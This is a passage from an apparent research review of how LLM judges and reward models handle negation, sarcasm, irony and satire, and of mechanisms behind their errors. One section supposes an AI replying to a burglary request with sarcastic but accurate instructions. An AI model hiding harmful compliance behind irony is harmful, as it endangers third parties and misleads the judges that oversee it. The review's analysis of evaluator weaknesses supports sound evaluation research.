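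Most of these judges still did far better than chance on negated questions. Qwen3-VL-8B is about as small as the judge in Bagaria and colleagues' study, and its kappa fell from 0.70 to 0.54. That is a serious loss, but much less severe than failing to follow five reversals in six. The tasks are very different, since checking whether a bench is wooden is easier than assessing medical advice, but the comparison is another reason to doubt that the 16.8% reflects only an inability to process negation.

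The human annotators answered only the affirmative questions. People also make mistakes with questions like "Is the bench non-wooden?", so the study can't show how much worse the judges are than a person answering the same question.

### Do stronger judges make these mistakes?

There is little evidence on this. Han and Kim ran a more expensive model, Claude Opus 5.5, for reference. On the constructed cases, it flipped between affirmative and negated items in 3.5% of Korean cases and never in English. It flipped between conditional and exception items in 2.2% of English cases and never in Korean.

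These rates are much lower than those of most of the cheaper judges, but the comparison is uneven. Opus reasoned before it answered, while the other judges ran with reasoning switched off or set as low as possible. Opus also failed to return 9.5% of its verdicts overall, mostly because it ran out of space, though only about 2% were missing on the constructed Korean cases. Claude wrote both the items and the cases, so the low flip rates of Opus and Sonnet may partly reflect an advantage in reading text by a closely related model.

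## Do judges miss sarcasm and irony?

Verbal irony usually has no word that signals it, whereas a negated or conditional criterion does. A judge may misapply the "not" in "The refund has not been sent", but it doesn't have to guess that the sentence denies something. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) lists "Thank you for the advice; it's exactly what I needed" among its sarcastic sentences. The speaker is complaining if the advice was useless, but the same words are sincere if it was good.

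### What a reader has to infer

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they plan to clean the bathroom with bleach and ammonia, and it replies, "Great plan, mixing bleach and ammonia always ends well." People who know the mixture gives off poisonous gas will probably take the reply as a warning, and three theories of irony explain in different ways how they do so.

The philosopher Paul Grice, in *Logic and Conversation* (1975), assumes that speakers normally try to say what they believe. When someone says something obviously false but still seems to be cooperating, the listener looks for a related claim the speaker could mean instead, which with irony is usually the opposite. A reader therefore needs to know that the mixture is dangerous and to assume that the speaker knows it too. The theory has trouble with irony that isn't false. "Do try to contain your excitement", from the sarcastic refund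 reply, is a request, so it can't be false, and the speaker doesn't mean the opposite request either.

In *Irony and the Use–Mention Distinction* (1981), Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson argue that an ironic speaker repeats a thought without asserting it, to show disapproval or scorn. They call this echoic mention. The thought may be one that somebody else has had or one that people tend to have. The chatbot's reply echoes the user's belief that the plan is good, and the refund reply echoes the delight a customer might be expected to feel. A reader needs to work out whose thought is being echoed and what the speaker thinks of it.

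Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig, in *On the Pretense Theory of Irony* (1984), compare irony to acting. A speaker who ironically praises a bad plan pretends to be a foolish person praising it seriously to someone gullible enough to agree, and expects the real listener to recognize the pretense. A reader needs to notice the pretense and know enough about the speaker to distinguish the pretended view from the speaker's own.

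On all three accounts, the reader needs information from outside the sentence, such as the chemistry, the user's earlier message or the speaker's usual views. A judge given only the reply has no information about the plan that the reply mocks. Information that the speaker is a chatbot may even mislead the judge, because chatbots often praise users' ideas without irony.

A judge has to recognise irony and also account for it in its grade. A model might correctly answer "Is this sarcastic?" and still take the same reply literally when grading it for safety. Most of the research concerns the direct question.

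### Early tests and false alarms

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) used twelve short stories that end with a character's remark, which is ironic in one version of each story and sincere in the other. Models and people had to say whether the character believed the remark. In 2023, GPT-4 narrowly outperformed 50 human participants (p = 0.040), while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B did clearly worse than people. GPT-3.5 recognised all the sincere remarks but missed some of the ironic ones, and Llama 2 made mistakes with both.

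GPT-4 could therefore recognise irony three years ago when a story supplied the context. However, the GPT models occasionally answered "yes" and then explained that the character did not believe the remark, and Strachan and colleagues leniently scored the explanation instead of the "yes". A program that reads only a judge's label would have recorded the wrong verdict in those cases.

Social media posts are harder because they often lack context. In *SarcasmBench*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2024) had eleven language models label posts from six existing collections as sarcastic or not. The ironic posts in three of the collections were identified by hashtags such as "#sarcasm" and "#irony", which suggests that their writers thought readers might need the hint. GPT-4 Turbo was the best of the eleven, but on average it did slightly worse than RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on each collection's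 own examples.

Many of the errors were false alarms, in which a model called a sincere post sarcastic. The table shows results for one collection, iSarcasmEval, whose tweets were labelled by the people who wrote them. The counts here are calculated from the published rates, which imply that 38 of the 299 test tweets are sarcastic.

| Model | Examples in the prompt | Sarcastic tweets recognised (of 38) | Sincere tweets called sarcastic (of 261) |
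|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | none | 38 | 259 |
| Llama 3 8B | two | 3 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | two | 28 | 134 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | two | 37 | 189 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | two | 34 | 58 |

Without examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B found every sarcastic tweet because it labeled nearly every tweet sarcastic. Adding one sarcastic and one sincere example changed more than 280 of its 299 labels, and it then labeled almost none of the tweets sarcastic. Even GPT-4 Turbo was wrong more often than right when it labeled a tweet sarcastic.

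Some of these false alarms may be reasonable, because the writer's own label records what they meant, and a tweet meant sincerely can still sound sarcastic to everyone else. Yi, Xia and Long (2025), in *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning*, show how much the collections differ. In some, writers labelled their own posts, while in others, students or paid online workers did the labelling. BERT scored 0.80 when trained and tested on posts from debate forums, and 0.69 when trained and tested on self-labelled tweets. When trained on one of these two collections and tested on the other, it scored 0.30 in one direction and 0.48 in the other.

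The collections also differ in platform, length and type of irony, so the labels are not the only possible cause. Still, a detector trained on one collection seems to learn partly what that collection counts as sarcasm. RoBERTa's small lead over GPT-4 Turbo is therefore weak evidence that RoBERTa understood irony better.

### Sorting sarcasm into seven types

*Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 690 lines of dialogue, mostly from television comedies. Four annotators sorted the sarcastic lines into seven types, and a fifth relabelled all the lines as a check. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5, had to label each line as one of these types or as "not sarcasm".

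The highest accuracy was 57.1%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prompt that made it reason step by step. The published rates imply that about 51% of the lines are not sarcastic, so a program that always answered "not sarcasm" would score only about six points lower.

Gao and colleagues also tried a prompt in which the model had to name the emotion of the context, then the emotion of the line, and look for a mismatch. The table compares Claude's accuracy under the two prompts with the fifth annotator's.

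| Type of line | Claude, step by step | Claude, emotions | Fifth annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding (frustration behind politeness) | 6% | 9% | 39% |
| Deadpan (flat tone) | 33% | 50% | 55% |
| Polite (insincere compliments) | 10% | 33% | 57% |
| Obnoxious (rude, aimed at others) | 25% | 39% | 67% |
| Raging (exaggerated anger) | 25% | 42% | 71% |
| Manic (excessive enthusiasm) | 20% | 20% | 75% |
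| Self-deprecating | 26% | 35% | 87% |
| Not sarcasm | 91% | 66% | 95% |

Prompting Claude to look for mismatched emotions helped it recognize most types of sarcasm, but the share of sincere lines it mistook for sarcasm rose from 9% to 34%. A developer who chose the prompt for its better results on sarcasm would also get these extra errors.

An answer counted as an error if Claude noticed that a line was sarcastic but chose the wrong type, so the low figures in the table are not detection rates. The models often chose "deadpan" when unsure. The raging and manic types each contain only about a dozen lines or fewer.

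In one false positive, a character catches his friend lying about walking a dog, asks whether the dog went down "Liars' Lane", and calls him a big liar. He is joking, but he does mean that his friend lied. All the models called the line obnoxious sarcasm. According to Gao and colleagues, the models reacted to exaggeration and contradiction and missed the light tone.

It is unclear whether asking a model to reason first helps with sarcasm. Zhang and colleagues found that it worked less well than giving examples, and suggested that people recognise sarcasm intuitively rather than step by step. In *Sarc7*, reasoning first gave the highest accuracy for four of the five models. *Sarc7* tested newer models on a different task, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

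### Criticism that looks like praise

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) had 59 low-cost models sort 1,000 invented posts about research papers into genuine praise, genuine critique, sarcastic critique, neutral questions and descriptions of procedure. This is the closest recognition test to detecting ironic praise in written feedback.

In one sarcastic post, the writer claims to be thrilled by a finding that holds "provided participant 12 remains in the sample". To recognize the sarcasm, a reader has to know that a result that depends on one participant is close to worthless. 47 of the 59 models called the post genuine praise. Another post enthusiastically praises a teaching method that raised test scores by 0.8 points out of 100, and 48 models took that as genuine too.

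In the half of the benchmark where all five categories are equally common, the models recognised 52% of sarcastic posts on average, compared with 93% to 96% in the other categories. Models varied widely, with the weakest quarter recognising 14% or less of the sarcastic posts and the strongest quarter 92.5% or more.

The other half of the benchmark is 500 sarcastic posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo had misread. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised all of them and GPT-5 Mini 99%, while Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a home computer, recognised 4%. All three are cheap enough for routine grading, so a developer can't tell how well a cheap judge will read ironic praise without testing it.

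The errors went in the opposite direction from those in *SarcasmBench*. Models recognised 94% of genuine praise, so they mistook at most 6% of it for sarcasm. The different material could explain this. Haman had the posts written to look positive to a literal reader, while Zhang and colleagues asked a yes/no question about real posts. Whether a model misses sarcasm or sees it where there is none seems to depend on the text and the question as well as on the model.

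The near-perfect scores Haman reports need some caution because no group of human coders set the correct labels. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and the same two models and Claude Opus 4.1 labelled them. Haman kept only the posts on which all three agreed, then checked each label himself. A score of 99% therefore means a cheap model agrees with three expensive ones on clear cases. The four top-ranked models are all from Google, and they may have had an advantage because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote half of the candidate posts and helped label them.

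### How far people agree about sarcasm

Real posts and conversations contain many cases that Haman's method would have removed. *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a dataset of sarcasm in Yoruba, reports a kappa of 0.77 among its annotators, which it describes as the highest known agreement for sarcasm. It cites values of 0.56 to 0.62 for English. In *Sarc7*, agreement between the fifth annotator and the majority of the first four was 0.67, on the harder task of naming the type of sarcasm. In *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis* (2025), Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues had people and models label sarcasm. According to Haman's summary, reliability was low for both.

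Sarcasm in speech is even harder to detect for a judge that sees only a transcript, because the transcript leaves out the tone of voice. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection* (2025), GPT-4o reached a macro-F1 of 67.5% and Llama 3 70B reached 63.6%. Macro-F1 combines missed sarcasm and false alarms, and gives equal weight to the sarcastic and non-sarcastic labels. Both scores are far below the best results on Haman's posts, although the models and tasks also differ.

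When people disagree this much, a model that differs from the official label isn't always wrong. A judge could also match the majority of annotators and still misread what the writer meant. Whether the majority's reading or the writer's intent counts as correct depends on the purpose. For moderation, how readers will take a post may matter more, whereas a company reading complaints wants to know what the customer meant.

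### What a sarcastic tone does to a grade

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tested how sarcasm affects a judge's verdict when sarcasm is not what is being judged. They took a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model's answers to Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares each answer with one by GPT-4. They made four altered versions of the answers and had GPT-4o mini judge them.

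The researchers made the sarcastic version by telling GPT-4o mini to rewrite every answer in an obnoxious and irritating tone but keep the factual claims. They made the incorrect version by hand, changing one important fact in each answer, for example from "always" to "never". The table shows how much of its original score the model lost.

| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
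| One wrong fact | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The judge clearly detected the sarcasm, but a 96% loss in score doesn't mean it rated the sarcastic answers as almost worthless. The score depends on how often the model's answers win, so a small disadvantage in every comparison can remove almost all the points.

Some penalty for tone is also justified, because the prompt told the judge to consider style along with correctness, completeness, conciseness and safety, and few users want an obnoxious assistant. Feuer and colleagues object to how heavily the judge penalized tone relative to factual errors, since a false answer does more harm than an irritating one. Their objection would be stronger if people had graded the same answers. A changed fact is also harder to notice than an obnoxious tone, which is obvious from the first line. GPT-4o mini may have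 dropped some content when it rewrote the answers, despite its instructions.

The test has a more basic limit as evidence about irony, because the rewriting changed the tone of the answers but was not supposed to reverse their meaning. "Obviously, genius, water boils at 100 degrees" is rude but true at sea level, and a judge can mark it down for rudeness without making any of the inferences that Grice or Sperber and Wilson describe. The experiment shows that a judge reacted to sarcasm as a style, but not whether it would understand an answer that means the opposite of what it says.

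### Would a judge look for irony without being asked?

In all the recognition tests, the researchers told the model to expect irony, a hint that a judge grading helpfulness doesn't get. Zhang and colleagues asked for a label of "sarcastic" or "non-sarcastic", and Haman listed sarcastic critique as one of five options.

Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 made more mistakes on the earlier items in a conversation than on the later ones, which suggests that the hint could matter. Each conversation contained several questions about whether a speaker believed what they had said, so the first few may have led the model to look for irony in the rest. This is only one possible explanation, and GPT-3.5 is an old model. But if this explanation is right, recognition tests overestimate how much irony a judge detects in ordinary grading.

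A judge could remark that a reply is sarcastic and still grade its literal meaning. GPT-4-Turbo made a similar error in the FBI test, where it sometimes mentioned a negated fact without penalising it.

### Grading explanations of satire

Researchers have also used judges to grade explanations of irony. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (2026) compared a model judge with three human annotators on 50 explanations of articles from the Betoota Advocate, an Australian satirical newspaper. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the explanations. The judge and the annotators had the same rubric and information.

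The judge's scores correlated significantly with the annotators' average on five of six dimensions (0.44 to 0.76). The judge was stricter than the annotators on all six, which matters little when ranking several models but could matter a great deal when applying a pass mark.

The annotators agreed on only some of the dimensions. The study measures agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 for none. It was 0.78 for whom the article targets, 0.36 for the quality of the explanation, and −0.11 for the account of what the article says on its surface. The surface account was also the only dimension on which the judge did not significantly match people, but this is weak evidence about the judge because the annotators agreed so poorly with each other.

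In *MuVaC* (2026), five volunteers and GPT-4o rated explanations of sarcastic dialogue from 0 to 5. Both ranked the MuVaC system second, behind Qwen2.5-VL 7B. These rankings compare whole systems, so the volunteers and GPT-4o could still have disagreed about many individual explanations.

Neither study tests whether a judge recognizes irony in the text it is grading. An explanation of a joke is usually sincere, and the judge has already been told that the original is satire or sarcasm. The studies do suggest that a judge can give useful grades on work involving satire or sarcasm once someone tells it what kind of text it is reading.

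### The bleach reply under two readings

None of these studies tested whether a judge rates the safety or accuracy of an ironic reply by its intended meaning, so the rest of this section is inference. The next table applies several criteria to "Great plan, mixing bleach and ammonia always ends well", as a reply to a user who has not yet mixed anything.

| Criterion | Literal reading | Ironic reading |
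|---|---|---|
| Encourages a dangerous act | yes | no |
| Discourages the act | no | yes |
| States that the mixture gives off poisonous gas | no | no |
| Could lead a user to harm | yes | yes, if the user misses the irony |
| Is respectful | yes | no |

A judge that reads the reply literally will call it unsafe, but so may one that understands the irony, because some users will miss it and the reply never names the danger. An "unsafe" label doesn't show whether the judge understood the irony. The first and last criteria are more revealing, because a judge that marks the reply as respectful encouragement has taken it literally.

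The third criterion gets the same answer under both readings. If the rubric lists a specific warning, the judge can check for it without interpreting the irony, and the warning is also what the user needs. If the user had written that they had already mixed the two and felt dizzy, the correct verdict would be "unsafe" under either reading, because the user would need urgent help and the reply offers none.

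### Mock compliance and joking refusals

Irony can also hide whether a model has complied with a harmful request. Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house. One reply begins, "Oh, what a lovely way to meet the neighbours", and then gives accurate instructions. The sarcasm expresses disapproval, but the instructions are just as usable. Another reply begins the same way but recommends ringing the doorbell and offering a cake, which is a refusal that looks like compliance.

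A judge needs to look past the tone in the first case and past the apparent cooperation in the second. In the first case, a sarcastic opening might make the instructions seem safer, as an opening apology did for GPT-4 Turbo, because both signal disapproval. It might equally make them seem less safe, given that GPT-4o mini heavily penalised a sarcastic tone.

In the second case, a judge that has learned to associate refusals with apologies may not recognise a refusal phrased as a joke, and would then count a safe reply as harmful. Training a model on such verdicts would push it towards stock apologies, even if users preferred the joke.

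Ironic feedback from users creates a similar problem. Suppose a company uses a cheap model to sort comments about its chatbot, and a customer writes, "Wonderful, it cancelled the one order I wanted to keep." If the model labels this as praise, as most of the models did with Haman's two examples, the complaint counts in favour of the behaviour that caused it. *SarcasmBench* suggests that a model told to watch for sarcasm may make the opposite mistake and treat sincere thanks as complaints.

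### Satire in moderation

A satirist may state a prejudice in order to ridicule it. In Sperber and Wilson's terms, the satirist mentions the prejudice without asserting it. A moderation judge that takes the statement literally will remove the satire, while one that treats every joke as harmless will let through sincere insults phrased as jokes.

*Harm or Humor* (2026) treats humour and harm as separate questions in a benchmark of English and Arabic texts, images and videos. It divides humour into harmful and safe, and harmful humour into explicit and implicit. It also cites earlier findings that small changes to a joke's wording can break a model's apparent understanding of it, and that models misjudge workplace jokes, especially when the offence is implied.

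Judges that score how funny a text is may favour harmful jokes. *Engagement Undermines Safety* (Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues, 2025) studied jokes written by six models. Stereotypical or toxic jokes scored 10% to 21% higher for humour on average. Stereotypical jokes were also 11% to 28% more common among the jokes that a model-based measure marked as funny.

People showed a weaker form of the same tendency in a separate satire task, where stereotypes were up to 10% more common in the texts they found funny. The scores could partly reflect human taste. These comparisons also don't show that the stereotype itself raised a joke's score, since harmful and harmless jokes may differ in other ways. But a developer who uses such a judge to train a model to be funny, and doesn't grade harm separately, risks rewarding stereotypes.

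## Why do judges overlook some words and overreact to others?

At least five mechanisms could produce the errors described so far, and several may operate at once. The evidence for them varies in strength. Some studies show only that a property of a model correlates with errors. Others change that property and check whether the output changes too, which is better evidence of a cause. Nearly all the experiments that changed a model's internal state used small open models, because outside researchers can't edit the internals of commercial ones. Most of the models in these experiments were also answering questions rather than judging.

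### Opposite sentences with similar representations

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called representations or hidden states, and updates them layer by layer to produce its output. If "The refund has been sent" and "The refund has not been sent" have almost the same representation, an evaluator that relies on it has little basis for scoring them differently.

The usual way to compare two representations *u* and *v* is cosine similarity:

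cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose, for illustration, that a representation has three numbers, one each for topic, polarity and word choice.

| Sentence | Topic | Polarity | Word choice | Similarity to the first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refund has been sent. | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
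| The refund has not been sent. | 10 | −1 | 0 | 0.98 |
| We have already paid you back. | 10 | 1 | 3 | 0.96 |

The negated sentence comes out as more similar than the paraphrase because the topic outweighs everything else. A similar effect may explain why BLEURT-20 gave 0.67 to a paraphrase that contradicted its reference, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from the metric's scores, not from measuring its representations.

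A model can also tell the sentences apart despite their high similarity, as long as its later layers use the difference. In the table, for example, a later layer could multiply the polarity number by 100 and separate the sentences easily.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared the hidden states of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, for pairs such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". Adding a negation moved the hidden state in much the same direction whatever the question was about. The average cosine similarity between a single change and the mean change reached 0.853. When the researchers subtracted the mean change from the hidden state of a negated question, Gemma went back to its answer to the question without the negation in up to 48.6% of cases.

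That experiment used only questions on which Gemma had handled the negation correctly. Even so, it shows that a modern language model can have a distinct internal signal for negation. Similar representations therefore explain the failures of older metrics better than they explain those of LLM judges.

### A negation that is too weak to change the answer

A model may detect a negation and still give the answer it would have given without one. Yoon and colleagues measured how often this happens by asking eight models ordinary questions and then negated versions, counting only the questions that each model answered correctly in their original form.

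| Model | Repeated its original answer to the negated question |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% |

(Llama and OLMo answered only text questions, while the others also answered questions about images.)

A model was more likely to repeat its original answer when it was more confident in that answer. Some of this repetition may be because few people ask what is *not* the capital of Spain, so a model might treat the "not" as a slip. When models did change their answer, the new one still belonged to the right category, such as cities, at least 87% of the time.

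Negation affects Gemma 3 12B's answer mainly by weakening the attention heads that retrieve the original answer and strengthening a favoured alternative, such as Paris. Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information between words. In one head, attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model handled the negation correctly, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated its original answer.

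When Yoon and colleagues removed what the selected heads retrieved from those words, they corrected only about 5% of the failures. Doubling the negation's effect on the neurons that promote alternatives corrected about 41%, and doing both corrected hardly any more. More than half of the failures remained, so weak suppression is at best part of the explanation. They also trained Gemma to make stronger corrections when its original answer was more confident. This raised the share of changed answers from 58% to 97% on one benchmark and from 47% to 85% on five others. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model rely on a few stock alternatives, but it did about as well, so the improvement alone doesn't confirm their diagnosis.

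*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports a second intervention, on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. These models build a representation of "not Y" in their middle layers, but some attention heads in late layers promote the affirmative answer. Disabling late-layer attention greatly improved accuracy on negated prompts, which should not have happened if the models had failed to compute the negation at all.

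### Reversing an answer from the inside

Checking a reply against records is closer to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, propose that models solve this task with negation roughly as follows:

*r* = *m* × *p*ₐ × *p*꜀

Here *p*ₐ is the polarity of the assumption and *p*꜀ the polarity of the claim, each +1 if affirmed and −1 if negated, and *m* is 1 if both describe the same event and 0 otherwise. The claim is true if *r* = 1, false if *r* = −1, and undetermined if *r* = 0. If the records contain "The refund was not sent" and the reply claims that it was, then *r* = 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1, so the claim is false. If the records concern a different order, *m* = 0 and the "not" should have no influence.

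The researchers tested this on Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. They searched for a small part of the hidden state that holds the product of the two polarities, then copied that part from one prompt into the computation for another, leaving the second prompt's text unchanged. When the copied part had the opposite value, the answer flipped between true and false in more than 99% of cases. They had found this part using only "did not", but the swap worked almost as well with "never" and "failed to". On 620 natural examples from MNLI, a standard inference dataset, it reversed the model's preference between true and false in 84.6% of cases for Phi-4 Mini and 91.4% for Qwen3-8B.

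This is direct evidence that the part controls the answer, but weaker evidence that it represents negation. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether it represents negation or just a decision between "true" and "false", because copying a finished decision would also reverse the answer. Their separate tests of each sentence's own polarity are more specific, because they include cases in which copying the decision would give the wrong result. In these tests, swaps at the end of the claim worked in 68% to 88% of cases.

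The researchers also chose these two models from the three that did well in a screening of seven models of similar size. Of the others, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B answered "true" to nearly every prompt. Even the selected models did worse on natural text, with an accuracy of 54.8% for Phi-4 Mini and 80.2% for Qwen3-8B. One likely difficulty is recognising that two differently worded sentences describe the same event. A judge might process the "not" but still miss a contradiction because it failed to connect the reply with the relevant record.

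These studies don't measure judging, but they suggest where judges might make mistakes. If judges behave like the models in the repetition test, they should miss negations most often when they were most certain about the original text. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged a double negative, it gave a correct reason and then the opposite of the correct verdict. This looks like a failure to act on a negation, but a written reason is not a record of the model's internal computation.

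### Surface features that preference data reward

Overreactions to style need another explanation, and the way reward models learn is a plausible one. The standard method converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(RM(A) − RM(B)))

Training then adjusts the model to make the recorded human preferences as probable as possible. The formula doesn't include people's reasons for preferring a response. If good responses also tend to be eloquent, the model may learn to give points for eloquence, because this makes the recorded preferences more probable. An edit that affects only eloquence will then change the score. LLM judges may pick up similar habits, since developers commonly train them on preference data too.

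*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) measured how features of a response affect its score from a small reward model with 435 million parameters. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the responses in a preference dataset for 19 features, and a regression estimated how many points each feature added when the others stayed the same. Harmlessness added 2.09 points and eloquence 0.81, on scores between −8.5 and 6.2. Positive sentiment also raised the score.

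However, an earlier version of the model, from before it trained on this dataset, gave eloquence 1.40 points and harmlessness −0.85. Training on preferences about helpfulness and harm therefore made eloquence less important. Further preference training can reduce a bias as well as create one, depending on the dataset. The regression shows only a correlation, because eloquent responses may be better in ways that the 19 features don't capture. Rewriting responses in a more positive tone often increased the model's disagreement with human preferences, which supports a causal effect of tone but doesn't show what happens inside the model.

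### Looking for unstable features with a sparse autoencoder

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), from a group at ETH Zürich, looks inside four reward models. Hidden states are hard to interpret because each number contributes to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state *h* as a much longer list *z*, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds *h* from that list. In its basic form:

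*z* = max(0, *W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

*ĥ* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

Training chooses the weights *W* and *b* to minimise |*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ‖*z*‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds up the entries of *z*, which pushes most of them to zero. In this study's autoencoders, *z* has 16,384 entries, called features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, but training doesn't guarantee this.

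The researchers found the words that most influenced each score and had GPT-4o reword them, for up to 15 rounds, until the reward model reversed its ranking. This worked for 28% to 64% of the pairs that a model had first ranked correctly. Because the procedure kept searching for a flip, these rates don't apply to ordinary paraphrases. Some of the rewording may also have changed the quality of the reply. In one example, a careful reply about heavy drinking became one that opens with "Wow" and calls alcohol a "go-to for unwinding", which a person could reasonably like less.

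A classifier was then used to tell the flipped pairs from the originals. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, its accuracy was 92% to 95% with the autoencoder's features but only 51% to 56% with raw hidden states, where guessing would give 50%. This is a correlation, and it may partly reflect GPT-4o's style, since accuracy for one of the models fell from 94.6% to 72.5% when Claude wrote the paraphrases. The classifier could also have learned to recognise paraphrasing rather than instability, because the study compared flipped paraphrases with original texts. Paraphrases that left the ranking unchanged would have been a better comparison.

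Suppressing the 200 features that had increased most in the altered texts restored the correct ranking for 14% to 49% of the paraphrase flips, so the features do affect the score. But it also reversed 8% to 23% of the rankings that had been correct on the original texts. Subtracting a single direction from the raw hidden state restored 5% to 32% of the flips. Suppressing the autoencoder features usually restored more, but most flips remained. The study also doesn't show that the features came from habits in the preference data.

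### The judge's own idea of a label

A judge trained on millions of discussions of "toxic" or "sarcastic" text may apply the usual meanings of those words instead of the definitions in its prompt. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, studied this with nine models and several datasets that define toxicity differently. For example, some count only attacks on a group as toxic, while others include any rude comment.

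One study asked each model to describe the concept it was labelling in its own words, then used cosine similarity to compare that description with the dataset's definition. Models whose descriptions were closer to the definition also labelled that dataset more accurately. The correlation was 0.41 after adjusting for differences between datasets (95% interval 0.15 to 0.62). None of the three measures of whether a model had memorised the texts had a similar positive correlation with accuracy.

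Adding definitions or examples to the prompt corrected only 34.8% of the errors that models made without a definition, and only 20.8% of those made with more than 90% reported confidence. The paper's appendix suggests that these figures include prompts with a definition from a different dataset, so they may understate how much the right definition helps. Even so, the right definition raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. In some of the uncorrected errors, the model may have been right and the dataset's label questionable.

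The share of comments the models labelled toxic was 7 to 12 percentage points too low with narrow definitions and 9 to 13 points too high with broad ones. The definitions therefore affected the labels, but each model's own concept of toxicity limited that effect. Reported confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whichever definition the models received, so it can't be used to detect a mismatch between the definition and the model's concept.

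Casanova and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. A causal test would have to change a model's concept of toxicity without affecting its other abilities. If the effect is real, it could explain why judges miss some overclaims. A judge told to check whether a claim goes beyond its evidence might instead answer the more familiar question of whether the claim is true, and then a missing "may" would hardly affect its verdict.

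### How a small shift becomes a flip

A judge can also reverse its verdict without misunderstanding anything, because a small change in score is enough when the score is close to the cutoff between verdicts. Suppose a reward model scores two responses 2.1 and 2.0. By the formula above, the first has a 52.5% chance of being preferred. If rewording lowers its score by 0.2, that chance falls to 47.5% and the ranking flips. If the scores had been 4.0 and 2.0, the same change would have lowered the chance from 88.1% to 85.8%, and the ranking would have stayed the same.

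For the next table, we assume that harmless rewording changes the gap between two scores by a random amount from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2.

| Gap before rewording | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31% |
| 0.2 | 16% |
| 0.4 | 2% |
| 0.6 | 0.1% |

The same judge could thus have a flip rate of 31% on one test set and 0.1% on another, even if it is equally sensitive to wording in both. The autoencoder study's search stopped as soon as a ranking flipped, so many of its flipped pairs probably ended up close to a tie, where even a crude intervention would flip some of them back.

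A cut-off has the same effect on single scores, and it can also hide real changes. Suppose that a reply needs a 7 to pass:

| Edit | Score before | Score after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sent" becomes "dispatched" | 7.1 | 6.9 | pass → fail |
| "May" disappears from an uncertain claim | 9.2 | 7.8 | pass → pass |

The judge reacts seven times as strongly to the lost hedge as to the synonym, but only the synonym changes the verdict. S and R would record one needless flip and one missed change. Someone who saw only the verdicts would think the judge was sensitive to synonyms but not to hedges.

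Arithmetic is enough to show that this explanation is possible, but it is less clear how many real flips it accounts for. It fits the smaller losses in JudgeSense with two ratings instead of five, and the many decisions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed near the acceptance threshold in the peer-review experiment. Neither study measured whether flips were concentrated among items that were close to a boundary before the edit.

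Near-ties also can't explain why scores shift in a consistent direction. Random shifts would favour each side about equally, but apologies and confident prose mostly raised scores. Learned surface features can explain the direction, and closeness to a boundary explains why a shift changes only some verdicts.

### Which causes fit which errors

| Possible cause | Best evidence | Missed changes | Needless flips | Irony |
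|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar representations | Indirect, from older metrics | yes, mainly in older metrics | no | yes, if the context is missing |
| Negation too weak to change the answer | Interventions in small models that weren't judging | yes | unlikely | only by analogy |
| Learned surface features | Correlation, plus a partial intervention in reward models | sometimes, if a confident tone hides an overclaim | yes | possible, since ironic praise sounds positive |
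| The judge's own idea of a label | Correlation | yes | possible, if a new wording suggests a different idea | yes |
| Near-tie or cut-off | Arithmetic | yes, far from the line | yes, near the line | yes |

Irony is an extreme case of similar representations. If a judge receives only the words "Great plan", the sincere and sarcastic versions have identical representations, and no change to the model can separate them.

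Casanova and colleagues found a related problem in toxicity labels. Models made their very-low-confidence errors mostly on short texts, with a median of 6 words compared with 22 for the rest. Many were fragments of gaming chat such as "noob" or "bot", which can be an insult or a joke depending on who says it to whom. Adding instructions rarely corrected these errors, presumably because a definition doesn't include the missing conversation.

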